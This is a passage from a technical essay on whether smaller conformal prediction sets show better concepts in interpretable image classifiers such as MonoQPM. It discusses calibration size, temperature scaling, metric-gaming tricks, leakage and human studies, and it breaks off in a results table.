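### The missing random split

Norrenbrock and colleagues don't report a random-split control, which would keep the number of concepts per feature and the number of classes per concept but shuffle which classes are grouped together. The rule for choosing the active concept would stay the same, and the sets would be measured again after recalibration.

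Random splits may reduce fuzziness too. Suppose a feature has 20 classes, divided at random into two groups of ten. If the true class has this feature and is the model's first choice (as it is for about 85% of CUB photographs), the rule takes points away from the ten classes in the other group. All ten are wrong, so the set will tend to shrink even though the groups mean nothing. But if the model's first choice is wrong, and both it and the true class have the feature, the true class has a 10 in 19 chance of being in the other group and losing points. A sensible split would take points from the true class less often, because classes that the model confuses tend to look alike and share concepts.

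We therefore expect a random split to do worse than MonoQPM on THR fuzziness and the negative log-likelihood, but it might get part of the improvement in APS fuzziness. The closest evidence on how much comes from two variants that used DINOv3's representation of the whole photograph instead of the region where the feature fired. Norrenbrock and colleagues say that neither could disentangle features consistently. On CUB both made the sets much worse, raising APS fuzziness from 2.75 to 3.52 and 3.39. But on Stanford Cars both were slightly better than the unsplit QPM, and on CUBCars one of them cut APS fuzziness from 3.82 to 2.92, most of the way to MonoQPM's 2.69. So a poor split sometimes reduces APS fuzziness.

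Norrenbrock and colleagues cite *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) for the idea that splitting neurons reduces interference. Kong and colleagues divided each neuron's inputs among several smaller neurons, kept the total number of nonzero weights the same, and trained the network further. They included random splits as a control.

In one experiment, a network with eight neurons had to recognise whether any of eight logical conditions was true. It was 78.7% accurate before its neurons were split. Splitting them so that the inputs for each condition stayed together raised accuracy to 99.4%, and splitting them at random raised it to 88.7%. The random split achieved almost half of the gain without using any information about the conditions. On image datasets, the researchers had to guess which inputs belonged together, and splits based on those guesses did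 only about as well as random ones.

Kong and colleagues split a neuron's inputs, whereas MonoQPM splits the list of classes a feature is used for. They also retrained the network afterwards, which gave it a chance to adapt to a bad split. These differences could matter, so their results show that a split can improve predictions by reducing interference even when it doesn't follow the real concepts, but not that random splits would work for a QPM. Without a random-split control for MonoQPM, the smaller APS sets are good evidence that the QPM's features interfered with unrelated classes, but much weaker evidence that the new groups are the right concepts.

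## How the result depends on the calibration data

Recalibrating a classifier can change the size of its prediction sets even when its features stay the same. In the earlier example with four species, nine calibration photographs gave a threshold of 0.70, and the set for a new photograph contained two gull species. If we replace the calibration photograph that scored 0.10 with a harder one that scores 0.95, the threshold, which is the eighth-smallest score, rises to 0.90, and the set for the same new photograph also includes the Arctic Tern. Before crediting a smaller set to better features, a researcher therefore needs to know how much set size varies between calibration sets.

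### How far coverage strays from its target

The coverage guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a researcher might have drawn. Each calibration set gives one threshold, and the true coverage at that threshold is usually a little above or below the target.

To see how much it varies, imagine ranking the true-label scores of every photograph in the population and writing each one's position as a fraction, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A random calibration photograph is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest of the *n* calibration scores, where $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, so its position is the *k*-th smallest of *n* random fractions. This position is also the true coverage, because it is the share of photographs whose true label scores at or below the threshold. If no two scores are equal, it follows a Beta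 distribution:

$$C\sim \mathrm{Beta}(k,\ n+1-k),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(C)=\frac{k(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}\approx\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}$$

For 90% coverage and 100 calibration examples, *k* is 91 and the standard deviation is 0.030, or three percentage points. With 2,000 examples, *k* is 1,801 and the standard deviation is 0.007. Halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many examples. The formula does not depend on the classifier, the score or the number of classes, so it applies equally to good and bad features.

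In *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, Marques (2023) used the distribution to calculate how many calibration examples a researcher needs. Ninety examples are enough for at least a 90% chance that true coverage is within five percentage points of a 90% target. Getting within one point takes 2,429, and getting within half a point takes 9,733.

A larger test set can't make up for a small calibration set, because every test photograph uses the same threshold. Marques shows that if *h* of the first *m* test photographs were covered, the next one is covered with probability $(k+h)/(n+m+1)$. In the example with nine calibration photographs and 80% coverage, the first test photograph has an 8 in 10 chance of being covered. If its set contains the true label, the chance for the second rises to 9 in 11; otherwise it falls to 8 in 11. A miss lowers the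 chance because it suggests that the shared threshold is too strict.

### What a small change in coverage costs

Raising coverage by one percentage point can add a fraction of a label or dozens of labels to the set on average, depending on how likely the labels at the edge of the set are. In the earlier photograph, the plausible birds have a total probability of 0.80 and 100 car classes have about 0.002 each. An APS set with a threshold of 0.90 contains about 50 car classes, and raising the threshold to 0.91 adds five more.

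Zhang and Bates prove that when a classifier's probabilities are correct, the coverage of a randomised APS set equals its threshold, for every input. The threshold then varies between calibration sets exactly as much as coverage does. If every photograph looked like this one, we could convert the variation in coverage into labels by dividing it by 0.002:

| Calibration examples | Standard deviation of coverage | Standard deviation of set size |
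|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 | 15 labels |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 5 labels |
| 2,000 | 0.007 | 3 labels |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 1.5 labels |

Average set size will often vary less with real photographs, because they differ from one another and many have few labels near the cutoff for inclusion in the set. But tasks with many classes tend to have long lists of unlikely labels, which splitting features is supposed to remove from the sets. Average set size, the measure most sensitive to interference, is therefore also sensitive to calibration noise.

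### Ten photographs per class

For MonoQPM, Norrenbrock and colleagues calibrated on ten photographs per class from the test data and pooled all the scores to get one threshold. The pooled set contains 2,000 photographs for CUB's 200 classes and 10,000 for ImageNet's 1,000. By Marques's figures, 2,000 is slightly too few to give a 90% probability that CUB coverage is within one percentage point of 90%, and 10,000 is enough to give the same probability that ImageNet coverage is within half a point.

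The Beta distribution is only an approximation here. It probably overstates the standard deviations a little, because taking a fixed number of photographs from each class removes the variation that comes from over-representing some classes by chance. On CUB, the calibration and test data also differ slightly, because the calibration set gives every class equal weight but the 5,794 test photographs don't divide evenly among the 200 classes.

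Norrenbrock and colleagues also checked coverage, using a measure they call average calibration error. If coverage is right at every level, the p-values of the true labels should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The error is the average distance between the sorted p-values and an even spacing. For APS on CUB, it was 0.57 percentage points for the unsplit QPM and 0.68 for MonoQPM. On ImageNet, the errors were 0.34 and 0.29, respectively.

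Random sampling alone would produce a coverage error of about 0.9 points with CUB's numbers of calibration and test photographs, and about 0.35 with ImageNet's. The reported errors are no larger than that, so there is no sign that MonoQPM's sets shrank because they missed the true label more often. But the error doesn't show whether coverage was above or below the target, or how far off it was at any one coverage level. Both models' actual coverage at the 88% level would be more informative for a claim about set size at that level.

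Calibration size also affects observed fuzziness. With $n$ calibration photographs, a p-value can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$, so each false label contributes at least that much. With *K* classes, this adds $(K-1)/(n+1)$ to the fuzziness of every model, which is about 0.10 on any dataset with ten calibration photographs per class. On Stanford Cars, the dense network's THR fuzziness was 0.24, so this constant accounts for roughly two fifths of it. With 100 photographs per class, it would be 0.01. The constant cancels when we subtract one model's fuzziness from another's, but not when we compare them as percentages or compare results from studies with different calibration sizes.

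### A separate threshold for each class

With a single threshold for all groups, the prediction sets might contain the correct label for 98% of gulls but only 82% of sparrows. To avoid this gap, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe calculating a separate threshold for each group of inputs, using only that group's calibration examples. If a group has no calibration examples, its threshold is infinite and its sets contain every label. Researchers can apply the same idea to classes by comparing each candidate label's score with the threshold for that class.

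Ten photographs per class are very few when each class has its own threshold. At 90% coverage, the threshold for a class is the highest of its ten scores. True coverage is below 80% if all ten scores come from the lowest 80% of the class's scores, which has a probability of $0.8^{10}$, or 10.7%. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives this figure. We would expect coverage below 80% for about 21 of CUB's 200 classes and about 107 of ImageNet's 1,000.

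For 95% coverage, a class needs at least 19 calibration photographs to have a finite threshold. With ten per class, every set would contain every label, so the average set size on CUB would be 200 for any classifier. The pooled set of 2,000 photographs is large enough to give a finite threshold.

More calibration data per class would help, but Zhou and colleagues point out that 100 examples for each ImageNet class would require 100,000 labelled photographs, twice as many as the whole test set used for MonoQPM. Pooling is therefore a reasonable choice for comparing average set sizes. However, two representations with the same overall coverage can distribute their misses differently across classes, so one may have smaller sets because it covers the hardest classes less often. Reporting coverage for groups of similar classes would show this without requiring a threshold for each class.

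### When damaged features look better

Small calibration sets can reverse the result of a comparison. Zhang and Bates saw this in experiments with blurred and noisy features. They used three levels of damage and calibration sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, and repeated each comparison on 100 random draws of calibration and test data. On CIFAR-100, the heaviest damage lowered the classifier's accuracy from 61% to 43%, close to the 40% it reached without the extra features.

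At every level of damage, the damaged features gave smaller sets than the intact ones in some draws. With more calibration data, the results varied less and the average difference generally settled at zero or in favour of the intact features. Both versions used the same calibration and test examples in each draw, so unequal data can't explain the reversals.

A reversal can happen because a few difficult examples determine the threshold. With ten examples and 90% coverage, the threshold is the highest score. Suppose one calibration photograph shows a bird half hidden by leaves. The classifier with intact features gives the true species a probability of 0.001, while the one with blurred features happens to give it 0.01. On every test photograph, the intact classifier must then include all labels with a probability of at least 0.001, and the blurred one only those with at least 0.01. The blurred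 classifier could easily have smaller sets, although it is worse on nearly every other photograph. With 1,000 examples, about 100 scores lie at or above the threshold, so one difficult photograph hardly changes it.

The theoretical limits on the reduction in set size are not useful with so few examples. With 1,000 classes, a cut-off of 0.0001 and miss rates that differ by five percentage points, the correction for miss rates alone is 0.05/0.0001 = 500 labels. Zhang and Bates found that the limits became vacuous when the calibration set was very small and the number of classes was large.

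The limits narrowed quickly with more calibration data. But how far the measured reductions fell outside the limits depended mainly on the number of test examples and very little on the number of calibration examples, so a small test set adds its own error to the estimate of average size. For CUB, calibrating on 2,000 photographs gives coverage a standard deviation of 0.0067, and measuring coverage on the remaining 3,794 raises that standard deviation to about 0.0083.

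### The same classifier with smaller sets

Zhou and colleagues measured the instability on ImageNet, using APS at 90% coverage. They varied the number of labelled calibration examples and repeated the procedure 100 times for each number. With fewer labels, coverage varied more widely and tended to be above the target. The distribution of set sizes also had a longer tail, because some calibration sets produced unusually large prediction sets.

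Part of the upward shift comes from rounding. With ten examples, the procedure has to use the highest score, which gives average coverage of 90.9% instead of the target 90%. Variation between calibration sets matters more, because coverage from a single set of ten is on average 6.6 percentage points away from the target.

To reduce the instability, Zhou and colleagues added unlabelled images to the calibration set. For each one, they calculated the score of the classifier's top-ranked label, then found the labelled image whose top-ranked label had the most similar score. They used the difference between that labelled image's top-ranked and true label scores to correct the estimate for the unlabelled image. With 20 labelled and 4,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the average distance between actual and target coverage fell by 77%, and the prediction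 sets became 5.7% smaller.

The classifier was the same before and after, so none of that 5.7% came from better features. For comparison, MonoQPM reduced THR fuzziness by 4 to 13% on its four main datasets. Those experiments used about 100 to 500 times as many labelled calibration images, so their results should be much less noisy. But a gain of a few percent from a small calibration set could easily come from calibration alone.

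### Calibration data from a different source

If calibration and test data come from different sources, coverage and set size can change independently. Suppose a researcher calibrates the four-species classifier on garden photographs and gets a THR cut-off of 0.30. For a misty photograph from the coast, the classifier gives the four species probabilities of 0.28, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.20. None reaches the cut-off, so the prediction set is empty. If many coastal photographs are like this, the average set gets smaller and coverage falls sharply. A researcher who looked only at set size would wrongly conclude that the features were more informative for coastal photographs.

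With an APS threshold of 0.85, the set for the misty photograph contains the three most likely species, one more than the set for the clearer photograph in the original example. The same shift can therefore make THR sets smaller and APS sets larger. Neither change fairly measures the features, because neither set has the coverage the researcher asked for.

An evaluation can separate the two effects by also reporting each representation's set size at the threshold that gives exactly 90% coverage on the test data. Finding this threshold requires the test labels, so it can't be used to make predictions, but it shows how large the sets would have been if calibration had worked. If the difference between the representations disappears at equal coverage, it came from the miss rates. Angelopoulos and colleagues also cover weighted versions of conformal prediction, designed for shifts in the inputs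 or in the mix of labels.

Loss of coverage can be evidence that a feature responds to something other than its intended concept. A "sparrow" feature that partly responds to garden hedges may give small sets with good coverage on garden photographs but miss many sparrows in coastal ones. It would score well if tested only on garden photographs. Testing on both kinds could reveal the dependence on hedges, provided the researcher reports coverage as well as set size.

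### Wrong labels in the calibration set

The effect of labelling errors depends on whether they are random or follow the classifier's own guesses. Let *r* be the share of wrong labels, *F* the share of correct labels that score at or below the threshold, and *G* the same share for wrong labels. Ignoring rounding, calibration chooses a threshold for which

$$(1-r)F+rG=1-\alpha,\qquad\text{so}\qquad F=1-\alpha+r(F-G)$$

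Zhou and colleagues derive a correction of the same form for calibration sets that mix real scores with estimated ones.

Random errors make the sets larger. Suppose that 5% of the labels are random picks from 200 species and that the prediction sets are small, so they almost never contain a wrong label. *G* is then close to zero, and to reach a target of 90%, the sets have to cover a fraction *F* = 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%, of the correctly labelled photographs. With 10% random errors, the sets would have to cover all of them, or grow until they contained some of the wrong labels too.

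Checking coverage on test data with the same error rate wouldn't reveal the problem, because the measured coverage would be 0.95 × 94.7%, which is the intended 90%. The noise moves the comparison to a higher coverage level, where unlikely labels matter more. Using the same wrong labels for two representations doesn't guarantee a fair result, because the one with smaller sets at 90% may not have smaller sets at 95%.

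Errors that follow the classifier's guesses have the opposite effect. If a researcher has no labels and uses the classifier's top prediction for each calibration photograph instead, these labels have the lowest possible scores, so the threshold is too low. As Zhou and colleagues explain, coverage then falls below the target, which is why their method corrects the scores of unlabelled images. The prediction sets also become smaller, since a lower threshold can only remove labels. If the labels come from one of two models being compared, that model has an unfair advantage, because its smaller sets would partly reflect agreement with its own predictions.

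### Making a fair comparison

Both representations should use the same calibration and test examples, because much of the chance variation then cancels in the comparison. If calibration gives each representation's coverage a standard deviation of *σ*, and the two coverages have a correlation of *ρ*, their difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. This is 0.0095 with separate calibration sets of 2,000 examples, where *ρ* is zero, and 0.0042 with a shared set of the same size and a *ρ* of 0.8. For APS, Zhang and Bates also used the same random number for both versions when deciding whether to include a borderline label. The coverages of MonoQPM and its unsplit QPM should be strongly correlated, because the two models share a frozen network.

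Sharing the data doesn't remove all the noise, as the reversals with damaged features show, so the researcher should also repeat the comparison over many random splits into calibration and test data. This takes little computation, since the classifier's probabilities stay the same and only the thresholds change. When Zhang and Bates chose CIFAR-100 features by set size, the THR sets were on average only 0.19 labels smaller than when they chose by accuracy. Over ten splits, the two averages had standard errors of 0.10 and 0.13, so the difference is about as large as its uncertainty. The advantage over choosing by Shannon information is much clearer, at 1.08 labels.

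Random splits reuse the same pool of examples, so they don't show how the result would change with a new pool. They also don't measure variation between training runs. Norrenbrock and colleagues trained most of their models five times and averaged the results, but don't report whether they also repeated the calibration split. If all five runs used the same calibration photographs, some of the calibration error would remain in the average. That error can't plausibly explain the 20 to 30% reductions in APS fuzziness, but it could matter for small differences in THR fuzziness.

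Coverage should be reported with every set size. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, coverage was 90.4% when features were chosen by set size and 90.2% for the other two criteria, so the smaller sets did not come from more misses. If coverage had been lower for the smaller sets, the researchers would have needed to compare the sizes again at equal coverage.

The examples used for tuning must be separate from those used for calibration and testing. If a researcher tries 20 equally good ways of splitting features and reports the one with the smallest sets on the test data, that one will on average look almost 1.9 standard deviations better than a typical one, assuming independent errors. Zhang and Bates avoided this by choosing features on separate data, repeatedly calibrating on four fifths of it and measuring set size on the rest.

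Norrenbrock and colleagues tuned the threshold that decides which classes receive each new concept in MonoQPM, but they don't specify which photographs they used to tune it. MonoQPM had less of both kinds of fuzziness than the simpler, unsplit QPM at every threshold they tried, so tuning can't account for the whole improvement. It could still have given MonoQPM a small advantage.

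## Changes in set size that do not reflect better concepts

Even with plenty of calibration data, prediction sets can shrink when the concepts haven't improved. The causes range from a rescaling of the classifier's scores to features that give away the class, and each needs its own check.

### Temperature

Dividing a classifier's scores $z_y$ by a temperature *T* changes the probability of each label *y* but not the order of the labels:

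$$\hat p_T(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_y/T}}{\sum_{y'}e^{z_{y'}/T}}$$

A temperature of 0.5 has the same effect as squaring every probability and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a classifier distinguishes 12 species. On a new photograph, it gives the Western Gull a probability of 0.50, the California Gull 0.30 and each of the other ten species about 0.02. The calibration photograph that sets the threshold is harder. Its top four labels have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the true label is the third. If the same photograph sets the threshold at both temperatures, the results are:

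| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| APS score, Western Gull | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| APS score, California Gull | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| APS threshold | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Labels in the APS set | about 7 | 1 |
| Probability, Western Gull | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Probability, California Gull | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| THR cut-off | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Labels in the THR set | 2 | 2 |

The APS set shrinks from about seven labels to one, although the features and accuracy are the same. The THR set doesn't change.

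Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, explain why APS is so sensitive to temperature. They proved that raising the temperature above 1 lowers the running totals of the sorted probabilities. APS scores are these running totals, so the true labels' scores in the calibration set fall, and the threshold falls with them. The size of a new photograph's set then depends on whether its running totals fall further than the threshold. Hard photographs determine the threshold, and it falls only a little because their probabilities are already fairly even. On an easier photograph the totals usually fall further, so more labels fit under the threshold. Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect. In the example, it raises the California Gull's score by 0.19 and the threshold by only 0.07. This reasoning applies to typical photographs, and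 Dabah and Tirer don't claim that it holds for every photograph.

Researchers usually choose a temperature that makes a classifier's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so this temperature is usually above 1. Dabah and Tirer measured average set sizes at 90% coverage before and after the adjustment:

| Dataset and network | Temperature | THR before | THR after | APS before | APS after |
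|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1.52 | 1.62 | 1.57 | 5.31 | 9.14 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 1.47 | 2.13 | 2.06 | 4.26 | 6.51 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 1.23 | 1.95 | 1.92 | 6.34 | 11.1 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 1.02 | 2.73 | 2.76 | 9.6 | 11.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 1.13 |

In the first row, the APS sets grew by 72%. About a third of the photographs got larger sets, half kept the same size and a small minority got smaller ones. The larger sets did make coverage more even across classes. In the 5% of classes where coverage was furthest from 90%, the average gap fell from 12.6 to 9.0 percentage points. A researcher who lowers the temperature to get smaller APS sets may therefore cover some classes less well.

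In *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024) chose temperatures to make the sets small. A temperature of 0.52 shrank the APS sets of one ImageNet classifier from 14.6 labels to 2.3, a far larger reduction than MonoQPM achieved by splitting features. They also proved that an upper limit on average set size falls with the temperature, though the limit can fall without the size changing. With another classifier, the sets grew again as the temperature dropped from 0.2 to 0.12, because the computer rounded the smallest probabilities to zero.

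APS sets don't always grow with temperature. *Conformal Correction for Efficiency May be at Odds with Entropy* (2025) reports that as temperature rose, they grew and then shrank on CIFAR-100, and only shrank on a dataset with far fewer classes. A likely reason is that very high temperatures make all the probabilities nearly equal, so a label's APS score depends only on its rank and every photograph gets the same number of labels. That number can be small. In Dabah and Tirer's first example, the true label was among the top five 95.4% of the time, so five labels per photograph would be more than enough for 90% coverage, but APS used 9.14 labels at a temperature of 1.52.

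THR set sizes change less because THR does not use the total probability of the unlikely labels. THR gives the smallest possible sets when the probabilities are correct, so a temperature that corrects overconfidence tends to make its sets slightly smaller. The same temperature makes unlikely labels more probable, which usually enlarges the APS sets. This is why the set sizes for the two scores moved in opposite directions in the first three rows of the table.

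An improvement in both scores is therefore better evidence than an improvement in one. Norrenbrock and colleagues found no temperature that improved both scores for the unsplit QPM on CUB. But lowering an underconfident classifier's temperature could improve both, by making its probabilities more accurate and removing unlikely labels from the APS sets. Researchers therefore need to repeat the test for each classifier, and Norrenbrock and colleagues report it for only one dataset.

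A more thorough test changes the temperature of both models. *LATA* (2026), a paper on adapting medical image classifiers, includes such a test. At 90% coverage, the new method's sets were smaller than the baseline's at every temperature from 0.6 to 1.4. But if one model is more confident than the other, giving both the same temperature doesn't remove that difference. It would be fairer to compare each model at its own best temperature, chosen on separate data.

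### Random empty sets

Min, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, describe a "prejudicial trick" that reduces average set size but makes the predictions worse. In their example, 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. One doctor, Alice, tells every patient to expect recovery in 0 to 4 years, and is right 60% of the time. Another, Bob, picks three quarters of the patients at random and tells them 0 to 5 years. He tells the rest that they will recover immediately. Bob is right for 80% of the first group, which is 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of all patients, the same as Alice. His intervals average 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 years and hers average 4, so he scores better on length with the same coverage.

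In classification, the trick returns an empty set with probability $1-p$, and otherwise a set with a higher coverage of $(1-\alpha)/p$. If $G(u)$ is the average set size at coverage *u*, the trick reduces the average whenever

$$p\,G\!\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{p}\right)<G(1-\alpha)$$

If 5% of the sets are empty, the other sets need 94.7% coverage to reach a 90% target overall. Leaving sets empty lowers the average set size if raising coverage that far makes the other sets less than 5.3% larger. Sets often grow much faster than this. When Xi and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with APS, the sets averaged 9.1 labels at 90% coverage and 20.0 at 95%. Returning empty sets 5.3% of the time and the larger sets otherwise would also give 90% coverage, but with an average of 19.0 labels.

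Min and colleagues created favourable conditions for the trick by adding a large constant to the scores of 300 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The sets then contained about 300 labels at 90% coverage and only a few more at 94.7%. They used RAPS, a version of APS with a penalty for low-ranked labels. Across nine networks, the trick made the average set 2 to 4% smaller with almost no change in coverage. For ResNet-50, the average fell from 302.1 labels to 290.3. This shows that the trick can work on a classifier, but these classifiers had been damaged on purpose.

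Observed fuzziness, the main measure in the MonoQPM study, is a good check for this trick. For the same ResNet-50 it got worse, rising from 212.4 to 239.1. We can reproduce this figure by assuming that the trick raises a label's p-value from *v* to 0.05 + 0.95*v* in 95% of cases and sets it to zero in the rest. For 999 false labels, the expected fuzziness is then

$$0.95\times(0.05\times 999+0.95\times 212.4)\approx 239.1$$

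By the same formula, the trick would lower fuzziness only if the false labels had an average p-value above 0.49. Random guessing gives about 0.5, so the trick would make any reasonably good classifier look worse. Other measures are easier to improve this way. Min and colleagues tried ten measures based on p-values, and seven improved.

They also propose a measure called interval stability, which is the variance in the size of an input's prediction set when the procedure runs repeatedly with the same calibration data:

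$$\mathrm{IS}=\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(|C(X)|\,\big|\,X,\text{calibration data}\big)\big]$$

Despite the name, a higher value means less stability. Alice's value is 0, because she always gives the same answer. Bob's is 0.75 × 0.25 × 5² = 4.7. For the ImageNet classifiers, Min and colleagues report values of at most 0.20 without the trick and about 12 with it. Their formula would give values in the thousands for sets this large, so the published numbers seem to be on a different scale, but the difference is still clear.

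A value of zero doesn't rule out a similar trick without randomness. Bob could give the useless answer to every patient whose file number is divisible by four. Each patient would then get the same answer every time, so Bob would pass the test. Researchers should therefore also report how many sets are empty. A value above zero can also occur without cheating, because the common version of APS decides at random whether to include a borderline label.

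The trick can't explain the MonoQPM results. The rule for choosing the active concept isn't random, and observed fuzziness improved.

### Features that give away the class

Prediction sets can also shrink because a feature has started to encode more than its concept, which makes it a better predictor of the label but a worse representation of the concept. Suppose eight species are equally common and four of them have white plumage. If a feature records only whether the plumage is white, the prediction set for a white bird must include all four white species to be certain of containing the right one. Now suppose the feature's value is 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 or 0.99, depending on which white species is in the photograph. Rounded to yes or no, the feature is still 100% accurate for "white plumage", but a flexible classifier can use the exact value to identify the species, so the set shrinks to one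 label.

This is leakage, and Parisini and colleagues' concepts-task leakage score would penalise it. There are three bits of uncertainty about the species. The true concept removes one and the leaky feature removes two on average, so the leakage score rises from 0 to (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The smaller sets are more useful for identifying birds, but "white plumage" no longer explains them. Zhang and Bates' theory doesn't distinguish this improvement from one due to better concepts, because it relates set size to all information about the label, including leaked information.

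Experiments have shown that leakage can improve predictions. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial datasets whose concept labels contained no information about the class. A bottleneck that passed on its exact concept scores still classified accurately. When it passed on only yes-or-no values, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

That experiment measured accuracy, which can't substitute for set size here. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) found only a limited correlation between gains in accuracy and reductions in set size. Norrenbrock and colleagues measured set size but not leakage, as did Zhang and Bates. The claim that leakage reduces set size therefore rests on theory and still needs a direct test. One test would be to round the concept scores of a trained bottleneck with many classes, recalibrate, and measure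 leakage and set size before and after.

Splitting features by class similarity can also shrink prediction sets without improving the concepts. Suppose a QPM feature responds to a dark eye, which ten gull species and ten sparrow species share. The feature represents one concept and doesn't need splitting, but a method that groups similar classes will split it into a gull feature and a sparrow feature. When the model's first choice for a photograph is a gull, the sparrow classes lose the points they got from the dark eye. The prediction set will tend to shrink, even though the original feature correctly detected the eye and the new "concepts" are just two groups of species.

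Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that their class-similarity baseline is "biased towards predictive performance". They trained QPMs of different sizes on CUB and used this baseline to split each feature in two. THR fuzziness improved in only 31% of cases and became 4% worse on average, whereas MonoQPM improved it by 8% on average. APS fuzziness improved every time, so THR is the more demanding test, but it still measures prediction. A split that followed species boundaries more accurately could improve THR fuzziness without capturing a concept.

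MonoQPM may have the same problem to a lesser degree, because it looks for groups along a direction that separates classes and uses the class scores to choose the active concept. Its "white seabird" concept can therefore switch off when the model's other features favour a sparrow, even if the original feature's response is unchanged. The concept's activation then carries information about the species that came from other features. Norrenbrock and colleagues don't report a leakage score for the new concepts, so we don't know how much this matters.

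A useful control would be to split features known to represent one concept. A researcher could train a QPM-style classifier on artificial images, give it a feature that detects only dark eyes, and split that feature by class similarity. If the sets shrank about as much as they do for features with two concepts, the reduction would not be evidence of polysemanticity.

### Training a classifier to produce small sets

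Conformal training, which *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers* (2021) introduced, makes set size part of the training objective. *C-Adapter* (2024) gives a short account of the method. For each small batch of training examples, the computer simulates both calibration and prediction. An ordinary count of the labels in a set is no use for training, because it jumps from one whole number to the next and gives no indication of which small adjustments would help. Conformal training replaces it with a smooth approximation:

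$$\text{soft size}=\sum_y\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat q-s(x,y))/\tau}}$$

Each label contributes nearly 1 if its score is far below the threshold and nearly 0 if it is far above. The constant *τ* controls how gradually the contribution changes. In the earlier four-species example, the labels had THR scores of 0.55, 0.65, 0.88 and 0.92, and the threshold was 0.70. With *τ* = 0.1 they contribute 0.82, 0.62, 0.14 and 0.10, which gives a soft size of 1.68, compared with two labels in the real set. Training minimises a weighted sum of the soft size and the usual classification loss.

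The soft size can be a poor approximation of the real set size. Jia, Shi and colleagues found in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds* that the two stayed far apart throughout training on CIFAR-100. They avoid the approximation by multiplying each example's classification loss by the rank of its true label, so an example whose true label ranks fifth counts five times as much as one whose true label ranks first. Their sets were 21% smaller on average than those from earlier conformal training methods.

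Training for small sets can work without changing the classifier's features. *Conformal Correction for Efficiency May be at Odds with Entropy* describes a module that adjusts a fixed classifier's output probabilities to give smaller sets. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, the average set at 90% coverage fell from 30.0 labels to 10.9. The module had no access to the classifier's features, so this reduction does not measure the quality of the concepts they represent.

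When a researcher changes a representation for another reason and the sets shrink as a side effect, the smaller sets are evidence about the representation. But if training directly rewards small sets, it will shrink them by whatever means is easiest, which might be changing the model's confidence or leaking class information. Conformal training could even encourage leakage in a concept bottleneck model, because concept scores that reveal the class make the sets smaller.

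Choosing settings by set size is a milder form of the same problem. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) tried five temperatures on the calibration data and kept 0.1, which gave the smallest sets at roughly the target coverage. That is reasonable if the goal is small sets. But if a researcher chooses the number of concepts per feature this way, the resulting set size is no longer independent evidence that the number is right, and the researcher needs another measure, such as agreement with labelled attributes.

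### Comparing a frozen model with itself

Two separately trained models can differ in confidence, leakage and training objective, so a difference in set size between them is weak evidence about their concepts. Comparing one frozen model before and after a single change is much safer. Both versions should use the same calibration examples, and neither should have been trained or tuned for small sets. The researcher can then test whether temperature or randomness explains the difference, and compare the change with one of the same form that ignores the concepts.

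The comparison between MonoQPM and its QPM meets most of these conditions. The network is frozen, its training didn't reward small sets, and on CUB no temperature reproduced the result. But the study lacks a random split and a leakage score for the new concepts, so we can't tell from the smaller sets whether MonoQPM found the right concepts or just made better use of the model's own class prediction.

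## Whether smaller sets help people understand a model

So far, computers have scored the prediction sets without people having to use them. If people understood a model better when its sets were smaller, there would be a case for using set size to measure interpretability despite its technical flaws. Experiments with people have tested the narrower question of whether a set helps them choose the right label.

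### Labelling with a model's suggestions

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a preregistered experiment, with the plan published in advance. Each of 450 people did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, picking the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. For each task, 50 people got no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set produced by RAPS, a variant of APS.

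To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured how often the top three labels missed the right answer on calibration data and used that rate as the target for the conformal sets. Participants saw the stated coverage but not the model's probabilities or its ranking of the labels. The last two columns of the table compare participants who had conformal sets with those who had the top three labels. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation between participants.

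| Task | Coverage of top three | Coverage of conformal sets | Average conformal set size | Cohen's *d* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Emotions | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Names | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 | 0.0008 |

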